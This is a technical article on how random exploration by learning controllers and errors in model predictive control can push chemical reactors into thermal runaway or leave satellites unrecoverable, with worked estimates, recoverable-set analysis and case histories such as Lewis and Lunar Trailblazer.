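# Safety risks of random exploration and of incorrect models in the control of chemical plants and satellites

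## Feedback control, exploration and model predictive control

A feedback controller measures a physical system at regular intervals and uses each measurement to choose the next command, such as a cooling-water temperature or a motor torque. Thermostats work this way, as do the controllers of chemical plants and satellites. Most controllers follow a rule that an engineer fixed in advance. Some instead learn their rule by trial and error, and others calculate each command as it is needed from a mathematical model of the system.

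Random exploration and incorrect models can both cause accidents in chemical plants and satellites. A controller that learns by trial must sometimes issue a command whose effect is unknown, and one bad trial can cause a toxic release from a reactor or end a satellite's mission. A controller that plans with a model makes no such trials, but if the model is incorrect, the plan may lead to the same accident without any sign of error in the controller's calculations. An engineer who deploys or evaluates such a controller has to estimate both risks.

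### Two example systems

The first example is a stirred tank in which a substance A turns irreversibly into a substance B and gives off heat, while water in a coiled tube cools the mixture. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a collection of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, describe the tank with two equations, one for the concentration $C_A$ of A and one for the temperature $T$:

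$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q\,(C_{A_f} - C_A)}{V} - w$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q\,(T_f - T)}{V} + \frac{(-\Delta H_R)\,w}{\rho C_p} + \frac{UA\,(T_c - T)}{V \rho C_p}$$

The first term in each equation is the flow through the tank, where $q$ is the flow rate, $V$ is the volume, and the subscript $f$ marks the feed. The second term is the reaction. Its rate, $w = k C_A e^{-E_A/R_gT}$, rises steeply with the temperature $T$; $C_A$ is the concentration, $k$ is a constant, $E_A$ is the activation energy and $R_g$ is the gas constant. The heat of reaction $\Delta H_R$ is negative when a reaction gives off heat, so this term warms the tank; $\rho C_p$ is the heat needed to warm a unit of volume by one degree. The last term is the cooling. Heat flows into the coil at a rate of $UA$ times the temperature difference between the tank and the cooling water, which is at temperature $T_c$.

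As the tank gets hotter, the cooling term grows linearly, while the reaction's heat term grows much faster, at least until A runs short. This is dangerous because once the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling removes it, the heating accelerates itself, which engineers call thermal runaway.

The second example is InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that two German universities built and launched in January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025, *LeLaR*) used it to carry out the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which had learned in a simulator how to point the satellite. InnoCube turns using three motor-driven reaction wheels inside its body. When a motor speeds up its wheel, the satellite turns in the opposite direction.

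The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what the system does next. A constraint is a limit that a quantity must not cross.

| | Reactor | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| State | Concentration of A; temperature | Attitude (four numbers); rotation rate about three axes; speeds of three wheels |
| Command | Cooling-water temperature, every 25 seconds | Torque of each wheel, every second |
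| Constraints on commands | 295 to 302 K | Wheel acceleration of at most 100 rpm per second |
| Constraints on the state | Temperature between 321 and 327 K | Rotation of at most 20° per second per axis; wheel speeds of at most 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm |

None of these limits marks the point where disaster begins. Bloor and colleagues chose the temperature band to demonstrate how their software handles constraints; they did not measure it on a real vessel. The satellite team tightened its limits shortly before the first test, to far below what the hardware can do (the wheels can physically reach 16,400 rpm), and crossing 20° per second switches the learned controller off. Still, the satellite's limits leave little time to correct a mistake. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, accelerating the long-axis wheel at the permitted rate brings the body to 20° per second in about six seconds,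 or six commands. The satellite has over four times the inertia about the other two axes, so the wheel reaches its own speed limit first.

### Learning by trial and error

A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses its next command from what it measures. InnoCube's standard policy is a short formula: the torque is proportional to the pointing error, with a second term that brakes the rotation, and engineers tuned its factors by hand. In reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the controller collects more reward, a number that scores each step. With $\pi$ for the policy and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the rewards of successive steps, the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest value of

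$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what may happen under the policy, $T$ is here the number of steps in a run, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. For the reactor the reward is minus the squared distance from the desired concentration. For the satellite it is large within about one degree of the target and smaller on the way there, with penalties for turning away or rotating fast.

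A learner picks up only what its reward and training contain. Djebko and colleagues trained their first agent with no limit on the rotation rate, and they warned that the rate might exceed 20° per second on the way to a distant attitude. In the reactor, Bloor and colleagues trained one policy to track the concentration alone and another with an added penalty for leaving the temperature band. Once trained, the first policy left the band with a measured probability of 0.0727 and the second with 0.0003. But the penalty is zero everywhere inside the band, so the learner can discover it only by leaving the band, which does no harm in a simulator.

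Exploration means issuing commands that do not currently look best in order to learn from the results. Suppose that the reactor's learner has mostly used cooling water at 300 K, with tolerable results, and that an unlucky early trial left it with too low an estimate for 297 K. If it always takes the command with the highest estimate, it will never use 297 K again and so will never correct the error.

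In 1992, the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still starts from that division. Undirected exploration tries commands at random, without using what is known about which ones are informative or dangerous. The first of its two common forms is epsilon-greedy, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as taking a random command with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise taking the one that seems best. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the reactor would receive about 173 random cooling commands a day, and the satellite three random torques a minute.

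The second form adds Gaussian noise to every command:

$$u_t = \mu(x_t) + \sigma(x_t)\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $\mu$ the command that the policy prefers, $\sigma$ the typical size of the deviation and $\xi_t$ a fresh random number. Most deviations are small, but large ones occasionally occur. Engineers often smooth the noise over time. Djebko and colleagues made the noise a function of the satellite's state to keep the control signals from oscillating.

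A designer can limit noisy commands to the permitted range, but this does not bound the state. For example, Bloor and colleagues' first policy could only command temperatures from 295 to 302 K, yet the reactor still left its temperature band.

Directed exploration chooses commands for the information they are expected to give. Thrun and Moller described an early version in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, and named chemical control and flight control among the tasks where random trials become needlessly costly. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting a wall or an obstacle. It learned a model of its surroundings and a "competence map", a second network that predicted how wrong the model would be for each action, and it explored by favouring actions with large predicted errors. Under random exploration the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and never learned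 a path to the goal. Under directed exploration it crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found the two best paths. The final model error was 2.5% of its starting value with random exploration and 0.4% with directed exploration.

Four thousand crashes would be too many for a chemical reactor. The competence map directed the robot towards whatever was unfamiliar, whether or not it was dangerous. A separate mechanism, which switched exploration off when the model predicted a collision, was at least partly responsible for limiting the crashes, and it is only as reliable as the model. Directed exploration improves safety by reducing the number of trials needed, but actions chosen for the information they provide can still be dangerous.

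*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) put this problem on the AI safety agenda as "safe exploration", while acknowledging the sizable literature that already existed. It notes that epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, and that a more sophisticated explorer might do more damage than scattered random actions because it follows a bad plan consistently. It also says that hard-coded overrides work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. A small satellite is closer to that case than a power grid is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) later stated the requirement that a controller respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

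### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) also amounts to a policy, since it turns each measured state into a command, but it needs no training by trial. It relies on a prediction model, the equations and parameters with which the controller predicts what its commands will do. At every sampling instant it goes through the same cycle:

1. Measure the state, or estimate it where no sensor gives it directly. InnoCube has no star tracker, for instance, and in the tests its software tracked the attitude by adding up gyroscope readings.
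2. Predict how the state would develop under a candidate sequence of commands. The number of steps that the prediction covers is the horizon, $N$.
3. Search for the sequence with the lowest cost among those that satisfy every constraint.
4. Send the first command of that sequence and discard the rest.
5. At the next instant, measure again and repeat, with the horizon moved one step on.

Steps 2 and 3 together are an optimisation problem. In a slightly simplified version of Bloor and colleagues' notation it reads

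$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k-x^*)^\top Q\,(x_k-x^*) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(u_k-u_{k-1})^\top R\,(u_k-u_{k-1})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=\hat{x},\qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad g(x_k)\le 0,\qquad u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

The $u_k$ are the commands to choose, and $u_{-1}$ is the command already in force. The $x_k$ are the predicted states, and $x^*$ is the desired one. The first sum penalizes distance from the target, weighted by the matrix $Q$, and the second penalizes abrupt changes of command, weighted by the matrix $R$. The prediction starts from the measured or estimated state $\hat{x}$, and the prediction model $f$ gives the next state from the present state and command. The function $g$ expresses the constraints on the state, with a positive value meaning a violation (for the reactor its two parts are $T-327$ and $321-T$), and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted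 commands. Bloor and colleagues used a horizon of 17 steps for the reactor, about seven minutes, and set $R$ to zero, so sudden changes of cooling were not penalized.

A small example shows why the controller discards most of its plan. Suppose the temperature deviation $x$ starts at one degree, the model is $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$, and the cost is the sum of the squared deviations and squared commands over two steps. The best plan is to command −0.6 and then −0.2. The controller sends −0.6 and expects a deviation of 0.4. If a disturbance leaves the deviation at 0.7 instead, the controller makes a new plan that starts with −0.42 and never sends the old −0.2. Measuring again at every step corrects for many small model errors and outside disturbances. However, the correction comes one step late, and the new plan uses the same $f$ as the old one.

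In Bloor and colleagues' simulated reactor, MPC always kept the temperature within the allowed band and scored higher than all three learning algorithms they tried. This is little evidence of how MPC would perform in a real plant, because they gave it the simulator's own equations and perfect foresight of the disturbances. They did this to get an upper bound to compare the learning algorithms against.

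### Unknown effects and mistaken predictions

A prediction model always differs somewhat from the real plant or satellite, and this difference is called model error. The error can be in the model's parameter values or in its equations. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty within a known model structure from uncertainty about whether that structure represents reality at all. The InnoCube satellite's moments of inertia were within 2.5% of the design estimates, but its residual magnetism, which makes the Earth's field twist the satellite, was unexpectedly strong. Along one axis, it exceeded what a single set of the on-board magnetic coils could cancel. A planner whose equations omitted magnetism would have predicted the satellite's motion incorrectly, even with nearly correct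 inertia values.

The MPC objective above also has no term that rewards gathering information, so the controller does not explore to find where $f$ is inaccurate. If it holds the plant close to one operating point, the plant produces little data about any other.

A random command is dangerous because nobody knows its effect, while a planned command is dangerous when people are wrong about the effect they expect. Random commands are easy to locate, so an engineer can count them, shrink them or forbid them. A model error may affect any command the controller sends, and its effect on the optimisation depends on which part of $f$ is wrong and in which direction.

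Training in a simulator replaces some of the danger of random exploration with some of the danger of an incorrect model. Djebko and colleagues trained the network that commands the satellite's wheels for 500 million steps, which would take nearly 16 years in orbit at one command a second. Even the reactor policies, trained for 50,000 steps each, would have needed two weeks of continuous trials on a real plant. Simulation made the satellite's learning possible and kept the random torques away from the hardware, but the resulting policy depends on the simulator's equations much as an MPC controller depends on $f$.

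How much harm random exploration or an incorrect model can do depends on whether the system stays within the recoverable set. This is the set of states from which some available sequence of commands keeps every constraint satisfied from then on.

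## Identifying the states from which a reactor or satellite cannot recover

An engineer has to locate the edge of the recoverable set before estimating either risk. In symbols, a state $x_0$ belongs to the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ if

$$\text{there are commands } u_0,u_1,u_2,\dots\in\mathcal{U}\ \text{ such that }\ g(x_k)\le 0\ \text{ for every } k\ge 0$$

Here the $x_k$ are the states the real plant or satellite passes through, which may differ from those a model predicts. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) calls everything outside it the losing set.

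The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states that break no constraint now. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. Suppose that a satellite with InnoCube's wheels carried a camera that direct sunlight would destroy, and consider rotation about the long axis alone. The wheel can change the rotation rate by about 3.3° per second every second, so a satellite rotating at 20° per second needs about six seconds to stop and turns through about 60° in that time. If the camera is 40° from pointing at the Sun and turning towards it at that rate, the satellite has not yet broken a constraint, but the controller cannot stop it before sunlight destroys the camera.

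With exactly 60° to go, full braking is the only command that works, and almost any random command would be fatal, so it helps to judge commands as well as states. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) lists the pairs of state and command that lead back into the recoverable set. A policy is safe exactly when it uses only those pairs.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, show that the set of pairs an engineer can guarantee to be safe shrinks as the model becomes less certain, because every outcome the model allows must be safe. If the wheel's torque might be a tenth lower than the model assumes, stopping could take 67° instead of 60°, so the controller has to start braking 7° earlier to be sure of not overshooting. Yang and colleagues also rule out ending a trial just before the violation.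 Doing so would not stop a satellite from turning or a reaction from releasing heat.

For most real systems, nobody can compute the recoverable set exactly, and an estimate of it should be too small rather than too large. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* warns that if an analysis finds only part of the losing set (the states from which the system cannot recover), a command can pass the check and still lead to a violation some steps later.

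### The reactor's point of no return

For the reactor, a simple heat balance gives a first estimate of the edge. Take a well-stirred vessel with the same temperature throughout, ignore the flow through it, and assume that the reaction uses up a negligible amount of A during the period of interest. The heat released and the heat removed per second are then

$$Q_{\text{rel}}(T)=(-\Delta H_R)\,V k\,C_A\,e^{-E_A/R_gT},\qquad Q_{\text{rem}}(T)=UA\,(T-T_c)$$

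If the coolant is cold enough, the straight line of heat removal and the upward-bending curve of heat release, both plotted against the temperature $T$, cross twice in the relevant range. The reactor is stable at the lower crossing because, if it warms slightly, heat removal exceeds heat release and it cools again. The upper crossing is unstable. The reactor cools down if it is slightly below this crossing, but thermal runaway begins if it is slightly above, so the upper crossing is the point of no return for that coolant temperature.

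Warming the coolant shifts the line to the right and brings the two crossings together. The Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov worked out the condition at which they merge. There the line just touches the curve, so both the values and the slopes are equal:

$$Q_{\text{rel}}=UA\,(T-T_c),\qquad \frac{dQ_{\text{rel}}}{dT}=Q_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{E_A}{R_gT^2}=UA$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives the critical temperature difference between reactor and coolant:

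$$T-T_c=\frac{R_gT^2}{E_A}$$

For $T$ = 350 K and $E_A$ = 80 kJ/mol, the temperature difference $RT^2/E_A$ is 8.314 × 350² / 80,000, or about 13 K. If a reactor runs steadily at a larger difference, its balance is unstable and even the smallest disturbance will upset it.

The following table applies the two formulas to a vessel whose line and curve touch at exactly 350 K.

| Coolant | Reactor settles at | Reactor runs away above |
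|---|---|---|
| 330 K | 333 K | 362 K |
| 335 K | 341 K | 357 K |
| 337.3 K | 350 K | 350 K |
| 340 K | no steady temperature | any temperature |

Five degrees of warming in the coolant cut the margin from 29 K to 16 K, and a further 2.3 K removed it.

The controller can change the coolant temperature, so the recoverable set depends on the coldest coolant available. Suppose that this is 330 K, and that the reactor must stay below 370 K because a second, more violent reaction starts there. At 360 K with coolant at 335 K, the reactor is running away, but promptly switching to 330 K coolant would still keep it below 370 K. At 365 K the reactor is still within its limit, but no permitted coolant temperature can stop it from reaching 370 K. In practice the edge of the recoverable set is lower than 362 K because cold water takes time to reach the coil. A system for injecting a reaction inhibitor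 would enlarge the set by giving the controller another command.

The assumption of negligible depletion usually makes this estimate cautious. The remaining A can heat the mixture by at most $(-\Delta H_R)\,C_A/\rho C_p$, even without cooling. If that is 3 K, a reactor at 365 K will peak below 370 K. The edge therefore depends on the concentration as well as the temperature, and an engineer who assumes too low a concentration will place the edge at too high a temperature. Steensma and Westerterp (1988), in *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor*, studied reactors fed one reactant gradually, and concluded that safe operation requires avoiding a strong build-up of unreacted material. Cooling can cause such a build-up, because the reaction in a cold vessel falls behind the feed, so a command that lowers the temperature may bring the reactor closer to the edge.

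The other assumption, that the temperature is uniform, can make a reactor seem safer than it is. Semenov's theory represents a stirred reactor well, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, but viscous or solid contents can be much hotter in one place than another, and so can the contents of a reactor whose stirrer has stopped.

Temperature alone does not show whether the reactor has passed the upper crossing. In *Thermal risk in batch reactors*, Ni, Mebarki and colleagues also use its first and second derivatives, which show whether the temperature is rising and whether the rise is speeding up. In the heat balance above, with two crossings and a constant coolant temperature, both derivatives are positive only above the upper crossing. With no crossings, this signal comes late. In the example with coolant at 340 K, a vessel that starts at 340 K is heating only half as fast when it reaches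 350 K, as if it were about to settle, but then the heating speeds up.

### From runaway to toxic release

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes pressure as the cause of catastrophic failure, because the hot contents boil or give off gas until the vessel breaks. The temperature itself may do little damage. Heating can also set off a second reaction. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 runaway accidents, describes a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, where the intended reaction started at 38°C and the dye began to decompose at 195°C. In April 1998 the intended reaction produced heat faster than the cooling could remove it, and the kettle heated up until the dye decomposed. The explosion injured nine employees and scattered chemicals over the neighbourhood. The plant had already had trouble controlling the temperature in eight of the 32 earlier batches,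 and nobody had analysed why.

The consequences of leaving the recoverable set depend on equipment that the controller does not command. A relief device, such as a safety valve or a disc that bursts at a set pressure, protects the vessel by letting the contents out. If the device is too small, the vessel may still fail, as at Paterson, where the kettle's hatch blew off. Scrubbers and catch tanks can contain what the device lets out, but at MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, the vent led to the open air. In 2004, a runaway reaction there released toxic allyl alcohol into the community and forced nearly 200 families to leave. The company had moved from a 30-gallon test reactor to a 4,000-gallon one and added all the reactants at once. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger had about a fifth as much cooling surface per gallon. Runaway reactions also caused the Seveso release of 1976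 and the explosion at T2 Laboratories in 2007.

HSE advises comparing the time any emergency measure takes with the time available. Laboratories use insulated test vessels to measure the time to maximum rate, which runs from the onset of a runaway to its fastest heating. If all cooling is lost, this time is well approximated by $R_gT^2/E_A$ divided by the initial heating rate. A mixture at 350 K that is heating by 1 K per minute has about 13 minutes before it reaches its fastest heating.

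### How satellites are lost

A satellite can become irrecoverable in more ways than a reactor, and most of them take time. Solar arrays that point away from the Sun do no immediate damage, but the battery drains. Once it is flat, the satellite cannot turn its arrays back or receive a command to do so.

Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe built to map water on the Moon, failed in this way after its launch in February 2025. According to NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), a sign error in the sequence that pointed the solar arrays turned them away from the Sun, by 180 degrees according to NPR (2026). An alarm threshold set too low also triggered unnecessary fault responses, and the power system reset itself. A day after launch, the probe was cold, low on power and without attitude control. The board judged that any one of these faults could have been recoverable "given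 enough time". NASA listened for a signal until July, but by then the probe had missed the early manoeuvres needed to reach its lunar orbit.

Reaction wheels can store angular momentum but not remove it from the satellite. If the satellite and its wheels together have more angular momentum than the wheels can hold at top speed, the wheels saturate and the body keeps rotating, whatever torque the controller commands. A steady disturbance, such as the Earth's field acting on InnoCube's unexpected magnetism, can slowly saturate them. Magnetic coils or thrusters can remove the excess, so saturation ends a mission only if these fail or work so slowly that the battery runs out first.

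Propellant is different because no command can restore it. A controller that wastes it on corrections may keep every other quantity within limits and still end the mission early. The same is true of any other irreplaceable supply, such as the frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument on NASA's WIRE telescope. In 1999 the hydrogen escaped through a vent over twelve hours and spun the spacecraft up to 60 revolutions per minute. Even if the operators had stopped the rotation, the instrument could not have made its observations without it.

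Fast rotation can also break the satellite. The outward force on a part grows with the square of the rotation rate. One metre from the axis, this force is about 1% of the part's weight on Earth at InnoCube's limit of 20° per second, and about four times that weight at 60 revolutions per minute. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan's Hitomi Observatory* describes how Hitomi spun until its solar arrays and optical bench tore off.

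Several of these mechanisms combined in the loss of Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite that NASA launched in August 1997. The *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) traces the loss to the satellite's safe mode, which used thrusters to keep one axis pointed at the Sun. Rotation about that axis is unstable, like the reactor's upper crossing, and needs constant correction, but the only gyroscope in use could not measure that rotation. The thrusters fired too often, so the on-board computer disabled one set and then the other. The satellite drifted into a flat spin with its solar arrays edge-on to the Sun.

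Nobody noticed at first that Lewis was spinning, because its only crew was on a nine-hour rest break. For seven of those hours, no ground station could have reached the satellite. When the crew found the spin, the battery was 72% discharged, and by the next contact it was 82% discharged. Each contact lasted about five minutes. Under this pressure, the crew sent three thruster commands but addressed two of them incorrectly, and they never heard from the satellite again.

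Whether a state is recoverable depends on when someone can next act. If a tumbling satellite draws 10 watts from a battery with 60 watt-hours left, the battery will run out in six hours. The satellite may be recoverable if operators can contact it in two hours, but if the next contact is seven hours away, it is lost unless its own software can point it back at the Sun. A learned controller can leave even less time, because the InnoCube satellite can reach its rotation limit in six commands, long before anyone on the ground could respond.

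### The ability to return

The theory behind many exploration algorithms excludes such states by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) summarises this assumption as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". One well-known algorithm, R-MAX, plans as if every poorly known command earned the highest possible reward. This is an efficient way to learn if every state can be reached again, because trying a command that earns little wastes only time. In a reactor, the poorly known commands include those that lead to states from which it cannot recover, because nobody has tried them. R-MAX would try them, and its guarantee of learning efficiently would no longer apply.

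Moldovan and Abbeel propose that exploration should preserve the ability to return. Let $\pi_o$ be the exploring policy, $s_0$ a home state, $T$ here the moment at which someone recalls the system, $S_T$ its state at that moment, and $\beta$ the belief about how the system might behave. The exploring policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

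For a model helicopter learning to fly, this means it can land safely with probability $\delta$ whenever the experimenter ends the trial.

A single return policy has to work for every model that the belief allows. For example, a tumbling satellite may have enough charge for only one attempt to stop. If one sign of coil current would slow the rotation but the engineer does not know which, the satellite should not have entered that state. Planning with the average of the possible models is no substitute, because Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the average makes an unsafe policy look safe.

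They also object to defining safety by a list of safe states in systems where chance plays a part, which seems to count against the recoverable set. If a command has a 1% chance of causing irreversible damage, a policy that uses it once has a 99% chance of avoiding the damage, but one that uses it a hundred times has only a 37% chance. Labelling the state or the command as safe or unsafe doesn't capture this difference. A set of states is enough where an engineer can put firm bounds on every disturbance. Otherwise, the safety estimate has to account for how many times the system is exposed to the risk.

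The method is hard to compute for chemical plants and satellites. Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and tested it on maps of up to 50 by 100 squares, including Martian terrain. By comparison, InnoCube's state has ten numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels gives ten billion states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar guarantee with less computation, also for a rover exploring an unknown map.

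The criterion is still useful with two changes. First, "home" should be a set of states, because a satellite that has used propellant can never return to its exact starting state. The set could include any state in which the satellite points at the Sun with a charged battery and a reserve of propellant. Second, the engineer has to verify that the home states are safe. Lewis and Lunar Trailblazer were both lost through faults in the safe modes that were supposed to serve as home. Returning home is also a stronger requirement than staying within constraints. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a robot that can avoid failure forever but cannot reach its target because obstacles block the way. Similarly, a satellite in sunlight without propellant may stay within its constraints but cannot return to a home state that requires a propellant reserve.

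### Listing the irrecoverable states

An engineer can draw up the list in five steps:

1. Write down each outcome that nobody could reverse, such as a toxic release, a burst vessel, a flat battery or a broken structure.
2. Work backwards from each outcome to the states that lead there even under the strongest corrective command, allowing for delays.
3. Repeat this with equipment failed. For batch reactors HSE names loss of cooling, loss of stirring, and wrong feed rates or temperatures. Lunar Trailblazer's loss is a reason to consider failures in combination as well as one at a time.
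4. For each state, choose a measured quantity that gives warning, and confirm that a sensor measures it in the right place. At a plant in Himeji, Japan, in 2012, acrylic acid overheated in the upper part of a tank that lacked the thermometers to show it. Staff learned of the reaction from white smoke, and the explosion killed a firefighter.
5. Set the alarm early enough that the time left exceeds the time needed to notice, decide and act. For a satellite this includes the wait for the next contact.

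For the two example systems, extended to include propellant and a relief vent, the result might look like this:

| Irrecoverable state | Quantity that gives warning |
|---|---|
| Runaway that the coldest coolant cannot stop | Reactor temperature minus coolant temperature, compared with $R_gT^2/E_A$; a temperature rise that is speeding up |
| More unreacted material than the cooling can handle | Amount fed minus amount reacted, estimated from the heat removed |
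| Hot spot in unstirred liquid | Stirrer speed; temperature at several heights |
| Pressure rising faster than the vent can relieve it | Pressure and its rate of rise |
| Battery that will be flat before anyone can act | Remaining charge divided by net power drawn, compared with the time to the next contact; angle between arrays and Sun |
| More angular momentum than the coils or thrusters can remove in time | Wheel speeds together with the rotation rate |
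| Too little propellant to finish the mission | Propellant left; total thruster firing time |
| Rotation beyond structural strength | Rotation rate about all three axes, from gyroscopes whose range exceeds the limit |

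## Estimating what random exploratory commands would do

After listing the irrecoverable states, an engineer estimates how soon random commands would lead to one of them. The estimate requires the chance that a single step is unsafe and the number of steps, and the engineer can get both without a trial on the real plant or satellite.

### Exposure

Suppose that each step has the same small chance $p$ of taking the system out of the recoverable set, regardless of what happened before. The probability that $N$ steps all pass safely is then

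$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of causing an unsafe event, the expected number of such events over the 500 million steps of InnoCube's training is 500. At one command a second, the first would come after about 12 days on average, and if it were irreversible, no others would follow. The reactor policies trained for only 50,000 steps each, so the same $p$ gives each of them about a 5% chance of an accident.

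To keep the chance of any accident below 1% over 500 million steps, $p$ would have to be below about $2\times10^{-11}$. Confirming this by trial would take about 4,800 years of accident-free commands, because after $N$ steps without an accident, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/N$. The estimate of $p$ therefore has to come from the physics of the system.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, call a system $\delta$-safe if the probability that it satisfies every constraint throughout all time steps is at least $1-\delta$. (Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure, not the chance of success as in Moldovan and Abbeel.) If a controller runs indefinitely, no constant $p$ above zero meets this definition. For a mission of fixed length, the engineer can divide $\delta$ by the number of steps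 and allow each step that much risk. This works even if the steps are not independent, because the chance of at least one unsafe event is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

In practice, $p$ varies between steps. It is larger near the edge of the recoverable set, and usually larger early in training, before the policy has learned to correct its own deviations.

### Random torques on a satellite

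According to Djebko and colleagues, InnoCube's wheels can deliver 2 mN·m, and the satellite's moment of inertia about its long axis is 0.00985 kg·m². Full torque therefore gives an angular acceleration of

$$\frac{0.002}{0.00985}\approx 0.203\ \text{rad/s}^2\approx 11.6^\circ\text{/s}^2$$

so one second of it changes the rotation rate by 11.6° per second. If an untrained controller applies full torque in a random direction every second, the changes partly cancel, and the typical rotation rate after $n$ seconds is $11.6\sqrt{n}$ degrees per second. This passes the limit of 20° per second after about three seconds. Two torques in a row in the same direction are enough, so half of all runs pass the limit within two seconds, although the average is four.

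The time is inversely proportional to the square of the torque, so noise a tenth as strong would take about five minutes. The tightened limit on wheel acceleration allows about 30% of full torque. Under that limit, the satellite must receive six more commands in one direction than in the other, which takes 36 seconds on average.

The policy makes an even bigger difference. Suppose only 5% of commands are random, as in epsilon-greedy exploration, and the policy brakes at full torque the rest of the time. The satellite then passes the limit only after two consecutive random commands in the same direction. The chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05 × ½ per second, so it happens about once every 13 minutes. Under the tightened limit, it takes six in a row, which happens about once in 65 years. But an untrained policy has not learned to brake, so the estimate for the start of training should assume no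 braking.

Passing 20° per second would only switch off InnoCube's learned controller. To estimate the risk of an irreversible outcome, the engineer repeats the calculation with the rotation rate at which something breaks. Without braking, the time that random commands take to reach a given rate grows with the square of that rate. At full torque, they would take about a quarter of an hour to spin the satellite up to 360° per second, the rate that WIRE reached.

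### Random coolant temperatures in a reactor

The effects of past torques on a satellite's rotation rate add up, while the effects of past coolant temperatures on a reactor gradually fade. The danger of random commands therefore depends on how long each one lasts.

The vessel from the previous section has a critical coolant temperature of 337.3 K, above which the reactor has no steady temperature. Suppose the coolant normally runs 5 K below this, and the controller adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 K, holding each random temperature long enough for the reactor to respond fully. A draw then crosses the critical temperature when it is more than two standard deviations above the mean, which happens on average once in 44 draws.

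Now suppose the reactor takes about ten minutes to respond and the controller draws a new temperature every 25 seconds. About 25 draws fall within the response time, and the reactor responds roughly to their average, which has a standard deviation of $2.5/\sqrt{25}=0.5$ K. The critical temperature is then ten of these standard deviations away.

| Time each draw is held | Draws within the response time | Standard deviation of their average | Chance that the average crosses the critical temperature |
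|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 2.5 K | 1 in 44 |
| 2.5 minutes | 4 | 1.25 K | 1 in 32,000 |
| 25 seconds | 25 | 0.5 K | about 1 in 10²³ |

In the first row, a crossing occurs about every seven and a half hours. Whether it leads to a runaway depends on chance, because the next draw may or may not be cold enough to stop the heating.

These figures are sensitive to the margin. If the true critical temperature is 2 K lower than the engineer believes, 1 in 44 becomes 1 in 9, and the figure in the last row rises to about one in a billion. Averaging also slightly underestimates the risk, because a hot draw speeds up the reaction more than an equally cold draw slows it down.

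In the simple heat balance, a reactor that starts at its lower crossing cannot run away as long as the coolant stays below the critical temperature. Capping the commanded coolant temperature at 336 K would therefore prevent a runaway, provided that the engineer has the critical temperature right. The satellite has no equivalent cap on torque, because the effect of even a small torque builds up if it keeps acting in one direction.

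### Slowly varying noise

In both calculations, random commands have a larger effect when each one lasts longer. Under the tightened limit, the satellite takes an average of 36 seconds to exceed 20° per second if each random torque lasts one second, and 12 seconds if each lasts three.

Researchers have studied this effect mainly to make learning faster. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that real machines act as low-pass filters, meaning they respond weakly to fast changes. Successive random commands therefore cancel out, and the learner sees little that is new. Noise that changes slowly moves the machine further, whether towards useful states or irrecoverable ones.

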